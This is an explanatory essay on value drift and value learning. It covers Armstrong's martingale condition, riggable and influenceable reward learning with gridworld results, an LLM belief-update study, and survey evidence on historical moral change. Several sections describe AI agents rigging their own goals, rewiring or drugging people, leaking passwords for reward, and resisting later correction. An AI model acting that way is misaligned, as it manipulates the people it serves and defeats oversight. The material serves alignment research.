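Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argues that preventing value drift does not prevent moral development. He says that only some changes are improvements, and that a person's present morality includes a view about which ones are. If she forgets that view, later changes will be improvements only by luck. If she keeps it, she can still have new ideas and make new moral decisions, because doing so is good by the standards of her morality.

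This is right about a value learner and about an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its values imply, but it applies less easily to history. Someone replied to Nesov that modern values are far from what earlier generations would have chosen, even though people may have thought each change was an improvement when they made it. This is the same problem as Ord's puzzle about Mary at 20, 40 and 60, on a larger scale.

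The same reply also argued that a future in which an agent's values have changed need not be worse by its present values, because other things will change too. If the agent with two goods drifts to weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but its resources double to 200 units, the result is worth about 4.09 by its original weights, more than the 3.91 it had at the start. It would do better still with the extra resources and its old weights, but if it can get the resources only by changing, it should accept the change.

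Preventing drift is also dangerous if the values are mistaken. Suppose designers have given an agent weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but suspect that equal weights are correct. If they fix the weights and equal weights are correct, the agent loses 0.51 every year by the correct standard. Suppose also that an agent whose weights are left open to argument will find the correct ones, whatever they are, but will wander around them and lose 0.02 a year. Leaving the weights open is then better if the chance of a mistake is above about 4%. Fixing them could easily be better if arguments were as likely to corrupt good weights as to correct bad ones.

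An agent that is certain of its weights can't use this calculation, because it puts the chance of a mistake at zero. The designers have to do the calculation before they switch the agent on, since a realistic agent would resist a later correction.

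## Mathematical tests that separate learning from manipulation and chance

Designers who leave an agent's values open to argument need to know whether the agent is learning or manipulating what it learns. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty using the example of a child who wants a cookie. She learns right and wrong mainly from her parents, and she is sure they would tell her not to take it. She values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having asked at 1, and taking it after being told not to at −1. If she asks, the best she can do afterwards is leave the cookie, which is worth 0. Taking it without asking is worth 1, so she doesn't ask.

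The child maximises her utility and makes no factual mistake. Her three numbers are a fixed utility function over complete histories, like the one implicit in Dewey's value learner. But for her, whether taking the cookie is wrong depends on whether she asks. Armstrong compares this to believing that stealing cookies is wrong only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. An agent could follow that rule consistently, but nobody thinks values work that way.

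Some readers defended the child. Parents usually punish open defiance more than a deniable offence, so she may only be avoiding a larger penalty. She may also think that disobeying a direct order is a separate wrong, as many legal and religious codes do. Her numbers make sense in either case, but they fit a child who cares about punishment or obedience. A child trying to find out whether taking cookies is wrong would treat knowing what the answer would be as equivalent to hearing it.

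### The martingale condition

Armstrong called the property that the child lacks "conservation of expected moral evidence". Let p(u) be the probability that an agent now gives to utility function u being correct, and p′(u) the probability it will give to u later. The condition is that, for every u and every action a,

E[p′(u) | a] = p(u).

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. If an agent's beliefs have this property whatever it does, the agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction.

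The child gives no weight to the view that taking the cookie is wrong until she hears it from a parent. Her expected future probability for that view is 1 if she asks and 0 if she doesn't, so she violates the condition. If she satisfied it, she would already be sure that taking the cookie is wrong, because she is sure what the parent would say. Taking it would be worth −1 whether or not she asked, so she would leave it.

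The condition still allows evidence to change an agent's mind. The mayor who was choosing between a fish farm and an orchard had a credence of 0.7 in the human-only view. If she consults the adviser who is right 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that he will support that view and raise her credence to about 0.95, and a 34% chance that he will reject it and lower her credence to about 0.21. Her expected credence is still 0.7. But if she could consult a chaplain who always supports the human-only view, and her rule treated him as equally reliable, her credence would be certain to rise to about 0.95. She could then choose her moral view by choosing whom to ask.

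For facts that an agent can't affect, ordinary Bayesian updating satisfies the condition automatically. An astronomer can't plan a survey that she expects to raise her estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year. She could raise her estimate for next year if she could build pulsars. A value learner's rule can likewise make the correct values depend on events that the agent controls, so its designers have to impose the condition themselves.

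### Belief reflection and desire reflection

Philosophers had already studied similar conditions. Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's present beliefs should agree with what she expects to believe later. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, writes this as

Cr₁(X) = E₁[Cr₂(X)],

where Cr₁ and Cr₂ are her credences now and later, and E₁ is her present expectation. He then proposes a parallel principle for desires, called Desire Reflection:

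Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)].

Desire Reflection allows a person's tastes to change, so she may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. The principle rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Arntzenius points out that a merchant could exploit someone who violates it. If she would pay 10 cents now to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and will later pay 10 cents to change it back, she can lose 20 cents and still have orange juice. She might avoid the loss by foreseeing the second payment and refusing the first, but Arntzenius still finds the predictable reversal worrying.

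He needs only a weaker principle for his argument, that new evidence alone should not produce such reversals. Suppose a friend has the same values and initial beliefs as you, then learns something they can't pass on. You should follow their advice, and a better-informed future self deserves the same trust. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* notes that Armstrong's condition is roughly this weaker principle.

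Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the averaged form of the principle in *Desire Reflection* (2008). In his example, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error gives her a one in 10,000 chance of winning the same prize. Buying is worth $499 to her and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she plans to buy.

Mary will later learn whether she won, but by then she will have forgotten whether she bought a ticket. If she won, she will hope she didn't buy one, since $1,000 is better than $999. If she lost, she will also hope she didn't buy one, since breaking even is better than losing a dollar. Because she now expects to buy the ticket, she gives herself about a 50% chance of winning. She therefore expects to later value not having bought it at about $500 on average, although she values not buying it at only 10 cents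 now. So she violates Desire Reflection without making any mistake.

The averages differ because they use different chances of winning. Her expected future desire uses the 50% chance she has as a likely buyer, while her present value for not buying uses the chance of one in 10,000. Schwarz accepts a conditional version of the principle:

Des₁(X | Des₂(X) = x) = x.

Mary satisfies this version because she will value not having bought the ticket at $1,000 only if she wins, and she already values winning without a ticket at $1,000.

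Limiting the principle to information that could arrive before the choice would also avoid the problem, because whether Mary wins depends partly on whether she buys. The example doesn't affect Armstrong's condition because that condition averages the probabilities that utility functions are correct, not the desirability of particular acts.

### When a predictable change is reasonable

Even the principle about beliefs has exceptions. In a 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be almost certain he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, which covers only future beliefs that are rational and that the person will reach rationally.

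He applies these principles to the view that there is one correct utility function, about which people have credences. Effie is 20 and thinks that an army career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1. By 30 she will be 90% sure of one of these values, so she will rate the career at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these two ratings are equally likely, and their average is 5, her current rating. She therefore satisfies the condition, even though her values will change a lot.

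Fernando doesn't satisfy this condition. He wants to promise part of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he thinks his credences will shift for no good reason, he can ignore his future view, as he would if he had eaten the mushrooms. His partner Franklin prefers health charities to educational ones and knows he will come to prefer the educational ones. Unlike Fernando, he thinks both rankings are reasonable and that he will move between them in a reasonable way.

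Pettigrew uses Franklin as a counterexample to the weaker principle too. If the same evidence permits more than one view, a person can expect to move between them without ever being irrational. A predictable change is therefore a sign that something besides new evidence contributes to it, but that need not be corruption.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the martingale condition to measure how language models change their minds. Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, decisions on academic papers, and moral and political opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their views. Another model rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict each change in belief from the belief before it. A positive slope means that the model tends to move further towards the side it already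 favours. A learner that satisfied the condition would have a slope of zero.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum's value-laden questions. On those value-laden questions, each update would tend to be about 0.05 higher for a model that started at 0.9 than for one that started at 0.4. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. On the forecasting questions, setups whose slopes were further from zero also made less accurate predictions. The value-laden questions had no comparable check.

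A slope of zero would not prove that a model was reasoning well. A model that tossed a coin to decide which way to change each moral opinion would also have a slope of about zero, because its starting opinions wouldn't predict the direction of the changes.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

The models tended to confirm what they already believed. An agent that chooses its own actions can also steer towards values that are easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goals while pursuing them. In its model, a reward function assigns a number to every complete history of actions and observations, so it is a utility function over histories. Given a complete history h, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R.

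A process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the average reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

must be the same for every policy π, meaning every plan for choosing actions. This has to hold from any point in the agent's life, given what has happened so far. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function only by learning facts about its environment. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, so that

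P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about its environment, but they don't affect which reward function goes with which environment.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so it scores 10 on the banker's reward function, while succeeding as a doctor scores only 1 on the doctor's. The properties of this process depend on what the child believes about the parents.

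| The child's belief about the parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree on a career, the child learns an answer that was already settled, whichever parent it asks, but if they disagree and the child knows which career each would name, it can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

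When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child can't push the odds towards banking, but no fact about the parents determines the correct career. In one of the four possible worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the child certain of banking, so banking would have to be correct in every world where she would say it, including this one. Hearing "doctor" from the father makes the child certain of medicine, so medicine would have to be correct in this world too, but only one career can be correct.

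A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy does make it.

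### The gridworld experiments

The researchers tested the example on a grid of twelve squares. A robot starts next to a pile of money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move costs 0.1. If the robot asks neither parent, it gives each career a probability of one half.

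They compared this standard robot with a "counterfactual" one, whose correct career is whatever the mother would say if the robot went straight to her. They trained each version by trial and error 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the best policies when the mother's answer counts as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own process | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's score |
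|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot already knows what the mother will say, but its learning process counts her answer only after she gives it, so the robot walks to her and back. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money. In the second case, the standard robot behaves like the child with the cookie. It knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids both and takes the money while its goal still gives half its weight to being a banker.

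The third case satisfies the martingale condition, yet the robot loses more than half of the available score. It asks the father because he is closer, and half the time the mother would have disagreed with him. The size of this loss depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If the father were correct, asking him would be the right policy. But the robot's own process doesn't determine which parent is correct, so the robot can choose between them for reasons unrelated to careers.

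### Passing the test without learning

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can reverse its goal even when the process that sets it is unriggable. A fair coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can invert this rule so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts the rule and then plays to lose.

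"Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough" gives examples in which the agent interferes with people. Suppose a household machine thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to cook or to tidy, and plans to follow her answer. It could ask her casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires her brain to give a random answer, or one that predicts her answer and rewires her to give the opposite. All these actions leave a 50% chance of each answer, so they satisfy the condition.

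The reversals pass the test only when the odds are even. If the owner had a 70% chance of saying "cook", making her say the opposite would lower that chance to 30% and fail the test. Random rewiring can pass at any odds, because the robot can use a coin weighted to match them.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* explains that if real learning is slow or incomplete, an agent may randomise its own preferences as a substitute. Suppose the mayor's rule accepted the result of a weighted coin as settling the question about fish, with a 70% chance of the human-only view. By that rule, tossing the coin and then choosing would be worth 8.8, as much as consulting an oracle that knew the answer. But the coin gives her no evidence about fish. By her original credences the farm is worth 1 and the orchard 6, so tossing the coin and then choosing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, which is less than planting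 the orchard straight away.

Armstrong proposed a stricter condition that covers combinations of values and facts. Suppose the machine gives a 50% probability to the statement "Cooking is correct, and the owner would have said so if left alone." If it asks her honestly, the expected probability stays at 50%. Random rewiring lowers it to 25%, because the new answer matches her original one only half the time, and deliberate reversal lowers it to 0. Both kinds of rewiring therefore violate the stricter condition. The chess player also violates it by inverting the rule, because this changes the probability of the statement "The coin lands heads, and white's victory is the correct goal."

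Random drift is harder to detect. Suppose the agent that splits its resources between two goods starts with a weight of 0.5 on one of them, and a fair coin moves that weight up or down by 0.01 each year. This random walk is a martingale, because the expected weight next year always equals the present one. After 100 years the weight will typically be about 0.1 from where it started. The average weight is still 0.5, but the average loss by the agent's original values is about 0.02 a year, because drift in either direction makes the result worse.

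Honest learning also looks like a random walk to the learner, who can't predict which way her next piece of evidence will point. Unlike random drift, though, it ties her confidence to the truth. Among many people who reached 90% confidence through sound evidence, about 90% would be right. If they had started at 50% and drifted to 90% by tossing coins, only about half would be right. To make this comparison, someone has to know the correct answers independently, and in ethics people disagree about who does.

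### The theorem linking the two properties

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its reward function depends only on the environment, which is meant to supply the missing connection to facts. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, meaning that the agent can't shift its expected reward function. This follows because an agent's present probabilities for possible environments equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

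A partial converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes lead to the same best behaviour. This is compatible with the chess example, although the two seem to conflict, because the theorem allows the counterpart to use a new set of environments and new reward functions.

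The child whose parents answer independently shows how strange these can be. Let B and D be the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The researchers assign the following reward functions to the four worlds:

- 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker"
- 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor"
- 0.5B + 0.5D in the two worlds where they would disagree

If the mother says "banker", two equally likely worlds remain, one where both parents say it and one where only she does. The average of their reward functions is (1.5B − 0.5D + 0.5B + 0.5D) / 2 = B, as required. But in the world where both parents recommend banking, the child's true goal now gives success as a doctor a negative value, which nobody describing the original example intended.

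*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive construction, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but now a single fact, the ghost's opinion, explains them. The same process can therefore count as uninfluenceable in a model with ghosts and influenceable in a model with ordinary parents.

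New information can tell the two models apart. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and concludes that she has an 80% chance of saying "banker", while the father's chance is still 50%. The process is now riggable, because the child can raise the chance of banking by asking the mother. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, the chance of "banker" changes by the same amount whichever parent the child asks. An influenceable process is unriggable only because of a coincidence in the agent's beliefs, which more knowledge will usually remove. Someone testing an agent could therefore give it more true information and check whether it can now steer the result.

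### What has to be settled in advance

If the designers' model contains only realistic environments, requiring an uninfluenceable process rules out the chess player's trick and the rewiring, but it does not ensure that the agent learns from the right facts. The rule about pulsars is uninfluenceable for any agent that can't build or destroy them. Some drift would also pass, because if the decay of distant atoms decided each step of the random walk, the final weights would depend on facts the agent couldn't change. The agent would be learning about atoms and treating the results as moral discoveries.

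*Learning and manipulating learning* makes a similar point with two guards, one of whom always lies. A machine wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a random guard and accepts the answer, it learns a fact. The answer "cake" means either that the guard is honest and people prefer cake, or that he is lying and they prefer death. The machine may then give people death when they wanted cake, but it hasn't manipulated anything.

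A more careful plan can be worse in this respect. Suppose the machine accepts an answer only once it is certain which guard is honest. If it is almost certain, and expects that guard to say "cake" when death would be easier to provide, it can stop investigating before it becomes certain. It could also use the delay to force the honest guard to say "death".

The essay argues that facts about the world don't determine values without a rule that connects them, here P(R | μ). Armstrong accepts that this resembles Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The agent can't discover the rule by learning which environment it is in, so the designers have to supply it, as they have to supply a value learner's rule for what counts as evidence.

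Even a good rule for learning goals doesn't stop an agent from manipulating people to achieve them. One commenter on the essay imagined an agent with a fixed reward function that counts its teacher's smiles. The learning process is uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the agent has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent's goal is whatever someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can learn the goal but can't change it. If the goal is instead whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. The designers can prevent this by making the goal whatever the envelope would have contained if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but its message is no evidence of what would have been there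 otherwise.

The method requires the designers to choose a default course of events, and that choice can determine the answer. In the gridworld, the mother's word was final because the default was to go to her, and the father's would have been final if the default had been to visit him. If the default is that the agent is switched off, the method also excludes the agent's good influence. Suppose the agent pointed out a contradiction in its owner's moral views and she changed her mind. Her new opinion wouldn't count unless she would have reached it alone.

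There may also be no complete set of values for the agent to learn at the start. In the comments on "Uninfluenceable learning agents", one commenter argued that people's preferences about the distant future probably don't yet exist in enough detail to act on, and that only reflection could create them. Another replied that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise she would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded. If the first view is right, the designers must specify the process of reflection in advance, including whom the person talks to and in what order.

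A small change to an agent's abilities can let it manipulate a process that it couldn't manipulate before. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that gives access to a private part of an online forum to people who know the password. At first the program only checks what people type. The programmers then let it send messages so it can ask for the password. Because it gets a reward for each correct password, it now has an incentive to tell people the password.

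Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely before switching the agent on, and they could not correct the process later. Armstrong's compensation scheme, which makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values, lets people intervene, but then they have to judge which changes are improvements.

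The problem becomes harder when the agent's actions change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means for an AI system to serve people whose preferences it can influence. Each either tends to permit influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

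## Whether the historical record shows a direction or a random walk

A designer can inspect the rule by which an artificial agent learns its values, but nobody designed the process by which human societies change theirs. To judge whether that process resembles learning or drift, we have to look at history. Most people now condemn slavery, wars of conquest and burning cats alive for entertainment, all of which were once widely accepted. This doesn't by itself show that societies have learned, because people who had drifted to their present values at random would also find the past full of moral mistakes.

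### Why a random walk looks like progress

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Whither Moral Progress?* poses this problem. In one of his earlier dialogues, a character named Obert cites democracy and the end of slavery as evidence of moral progress. Another character, Subhan, replies that a random walk will look like inevitable progress if people measure progress only by distance from their own present views. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later made the same point with a graph of several random walks. It plotted each walk's distance from its own final position, so every line ended at zero.

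The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a society has n values, each represented by a number. At every step, each value moves up or down by s with equal probability, independently of all the other moves. After t steps, the average square of one value's total change is ts², because the moves are independent and average zero. Adding up all n values gives nts², so the root-mean-square distance between the society now and the society t steps ago is

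D(t) = s√(nt).

With 26 values and steps of 0.01, the society of 40 steps ago is typically 0.32 away from the present one, the society of 10 steps ago 0.16 away, and the society of one step ago 0.05 away. A historian who took present values as the standard would see 40 steps of improvement. The improvement would seem to speed up, because the last 10 steps cover as much of the distance as the 30 before them.

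The illusion is smoother with many values. A single value may cross its final level several times before the end, but with 26 values the distance at 40 steps is usually within about 14% of 0.32.

People who lived 20 steps ago would have seen the same pattern leading up to their own time. If they could also have seen the next 20 steps, they would have seen society move 0.23 away from their values and might have called it decline.

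Yudkowsky considered the reply that people can imagine descendants who are morally better than themselves. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and could picture a future civilisation that counted them as people. But he accepted that this doesn't prove progress has occurred. He asked his readers for evidence of a direction and for an explanation of how people come to hold an ideal that nobody held before, such as democracy.

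### Tests that avoid the illusion

The illusion arises because the measure of progress, by definition, ends at the present. A measure that someone could have chosen in advance avoids this illusion. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested the rate of violent death, which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues has fallen through history. Another replied that the conclusion would have been the opposite if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in war. A third pointed out that fewer deaths are not a change in values unless people also come to care more about preventing them.

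Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test that uses values themselves. He imagines that a culture's values vary on 26 parameters, each between −1 and +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, for example, and another at −0.3. Under what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers change at random, while under the Arc of History Theory they tend to move towards the objectively best values over long periods.

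If the best value for some parameter is +0.8, cultures near +0.8 should stay there or soon return. A culture at −0.6 should approach it with setbacks, perhaps moving to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls such values magnetic. If the Random Walk Theory is right, no value should be hard to leave, and any trend should be temporary and vary in direction between cultures. He suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to see, for example, whether societies that come to value democracy keep valuing it.

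Two statistical effects could be mistaken for magnetism. On a scale with fixed ends, a culture at −0.9 has more room to rise than to fall, so even a random walk will tend to bring it towards the middle. Measurement error has a similar effect, because an extreme score is often partly error, and the next score is then usually less extreme. Movement towards the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence of magnetism. Cultures approaching +0.8 from both sides would be stronger evidence, although a value can attract societies without being good.

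Another test, also from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, is to count how often a trend reverses. In a fair random walk, each step has a 50% chance of reversing the direction of the one before. If a value rises 80% of the time, that chance falls to 32% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

One commenter objected that people may simply try not to return to a state they have rejected, which would produce few reversals without any overall direction. A society that repeats its last move 68% of the time reverses at 32% of its steps, the same rate as the value that rises 80% of the time, but in the long run it falls as often as it rises. The two cases differ in how long each movement lasts. The value that rises 80% of the time goes up for five steps on average before it falls, and falls for only 1.25 steps. In the society that repeats itself, rises and falls both last about 3.1 steps on average.

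Survey errors can hide a trend by adding reversals. If a value never changes but each survey has its own random error, the results will change direction about two thirds of the time, because the second of any three consecutive readings has a two-in-three chance of being the highest or the lowest.

### How long a record has to be

A slow trend is hard to see in a short record. Suppose a value's average step is μ, and its steps vary around this average with a standard deviation σ five times as large. After N steps, the standard error of the average is σ/√N, so the expected result, measured in standard errors, is

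μ ÷ (σ/√N) = √N / 5.

Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The expected result reaches that threshold when N = (5 × 1.96)², or about 96 steps, but about half of records that long would still miss it by chance. A researcher would need about 196 steps for an 80% chance of reaching it.

The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral issues since 1972, now takes place every two years. At that rate, 96 steps would take 192 years. Researchers can partly make up for the slow pace by studying many values at once, if they can say in advance which way each should move. Following 32 values for three steps also gives 96 observations, but if the same events affect all 32, they may provide little more evidence than one value would.

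### Arguments that predict American opinion

Researchers need a theory to predict which way opinions will move. In *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues propose one based on the kinds of argument people accept. Almost everyone gives weight to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while it is mostly conservatives who give weight to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

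Suppose a town has 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and half of each group accepts gay marriage, which has the argument advantage. Each person hears one argument from a randomly chosen neighbour. An argument in either direction persuades a conservative who disagrees with it 10% of the time. Among liberals who disagree with the argument they hear, one for gay marriage also persuades 10% of the time, but one against it persuades only 6% of the time. On average, 2.5 liberals switch to accepting gay marriage and 1.5 switch to opposing it, so acceptance among liberals rises from 50% to 51%. Conservatives switch equally in both directions at first, but in the next round they hear slightly more arguments in favour, so acceptance begins to rise among them too.

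The theory therefore predicts that liberals and conservatives will move in the same direction, with liberals ahead. In 2019 the same research group reported that this pattern held across 44 years of American polls, and that opinions with stronger support from arguments about harm and fairness gained ground faster. Acceptance of gay rights rose sharply, while opinion on abortion barely moved.

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the theory's assumption about persuasion by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness were generally more persuasive than the other kinds, especially among liberals. Earlier experiments had given mixed results.

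Explaining past trends is easier than predicting new ones, so Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published a forecast, *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, before the next General Social Survey came out. They measured argument advantage with surveys that had asked people which general arguments could justify each side of an issue. People on opposite sides largely gave the same answers.

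The researchers compared three forecasts. One assumed that changes are random, so the best guess is no change. Another continued each opinion's past trend, and the third used argument advantage. They first checked how well each method, using data up to 2010, would have predicted opinion on 63 issues in 2018. They then tested their real forecast on 60 issues in 2021.

| Forecast | Typical error for 2018 | Typical error for 2021 | Direction correct in 2021 |
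|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | – |
| Past trend continues | 5.3 points | 5.4 points | 60% |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points | 68% |

The argument-based forecast beat the random-walk forecast both times, but only slightly in 2021. The pandemic had forced the survey to move from interviews to an online form, and the response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The police killing of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had also probably shifted some opinions suddenly. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Strimling and colleagues left out 14 questions connected with these events, and the argument-based forecast got the direction right 76% of the time.

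A success rate of 68% means 41 correct answers out of 60. If the questions were independent, someone tossing a coin would do that well only about once in 300 attempts. But many of the questions overlap, and the researchers sort them into 21 themes. If there were only 21 independent questions, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about once in 11 attempts. The 2021 forecast alone is therefore modest evidence of a direction, and the longer comparison for 2018 is stronger evidence.

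### Trends shared across the world

Schwitzgebel's test requires trends that different cultures share. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues looked for such trends in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), using surveys on 33 moral issues from 94 societies, mostly since the 1980s. They randomly divided the societies into two groups 300 times and compared how opinion on each issue had changed in the two groups. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. For the 25 issues with enough data, change in the earlier part of the record had a correlation of 0.66 with change in the later part. Independent random walks would produce correlations near zero in both comparisons.

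Attitudes toward homosexuality changed the most. The odds that a person considered it justifiable (the number who did divided by the number who did not) rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country would rise from 30% to about 45% in ten years.

Argument advantage predicted the worldwide changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63 across the 33 issues. Opinions also moved faster in the expected direction in societies where people relied more on arguments about harm and fairness. But support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although argument advantage predicted a rise. The researchers suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its economic effects. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, contrary to the prediction.

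*Emancipating Sexuality* reports a similar trend in "emancipative" values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. It finds that these values rose in the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, and continued to rise in the 2011–2014 round.

### Values that move apart

If all societies were approaching the same values, their differences should eventually shrink. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that differences between countries grew on 27 of 40 values from 1981 to 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, put each value on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how widely the countries' averages were spread. The spread grew by 141% for the acceptance of homosexuality and by 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience.

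Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. Australia's average acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan's rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, but in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

Divergence alone doesn't show which theory is right, because independent random walks spread out over time, but so do societies that follow the same path at different times. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 10% to 90% in one country over 40 years, and the same change begins in another country 20 years later. The gap between them grows to 40 percentage points in the first 20 years, stays there for 20 years, and then closes over the next 20. A researcher with data for only the first 20 years would see the two countries diverging.

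The growth in value differences between countries slowed. Among the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. They may later shrink, or they may simply have stopped growing.

One finding does count against independent random walks. The standardised link between living near each other and holding similar values rose from 0.16 in the first survey round to 0.35 in the seventh, as neighbouring countries became more alike and distant ones moved apart. Countries may be converging on regional sets of values rather than a single global one, or neighbours may be copying each other.

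### How much individuals change

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values replace them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to find out which matters more. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed some people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

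Their method depends on whether a change lasts. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be a person's three answers. The researchers predict the last answer from the earlier ones:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here β measures how consistent people's answers are, and α is a constant. If people have settled views and their answers vary randomly around those views, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and keep their new opinions, the more recent answer is more informative and φ is closer to 1.

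Of the 183 items, 75 (about 40%) showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed very little. For example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If these changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, so fewer than 1% of the people interviewed showed signs of a lasting change.

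Gay rights were an exception, since all six questions on the subject showed some lasting change. On some other questions, people under 30 changed more than older people did. A later analysis of more than 500 survey questions found even stronger evidence that most adults have settled views.

Generational replacement can still change a society quickly. Suppose 70% of the people who die accept some practice but only 30% of new adults do. If 2% of the population is replaced each year, acceptance falls by 0.8 percentage points a year, or 8 points in a decade, without anyone changing their mind. Much of the moral change in the surveys may therefore have happened among people whose adult values were nearly fixed.

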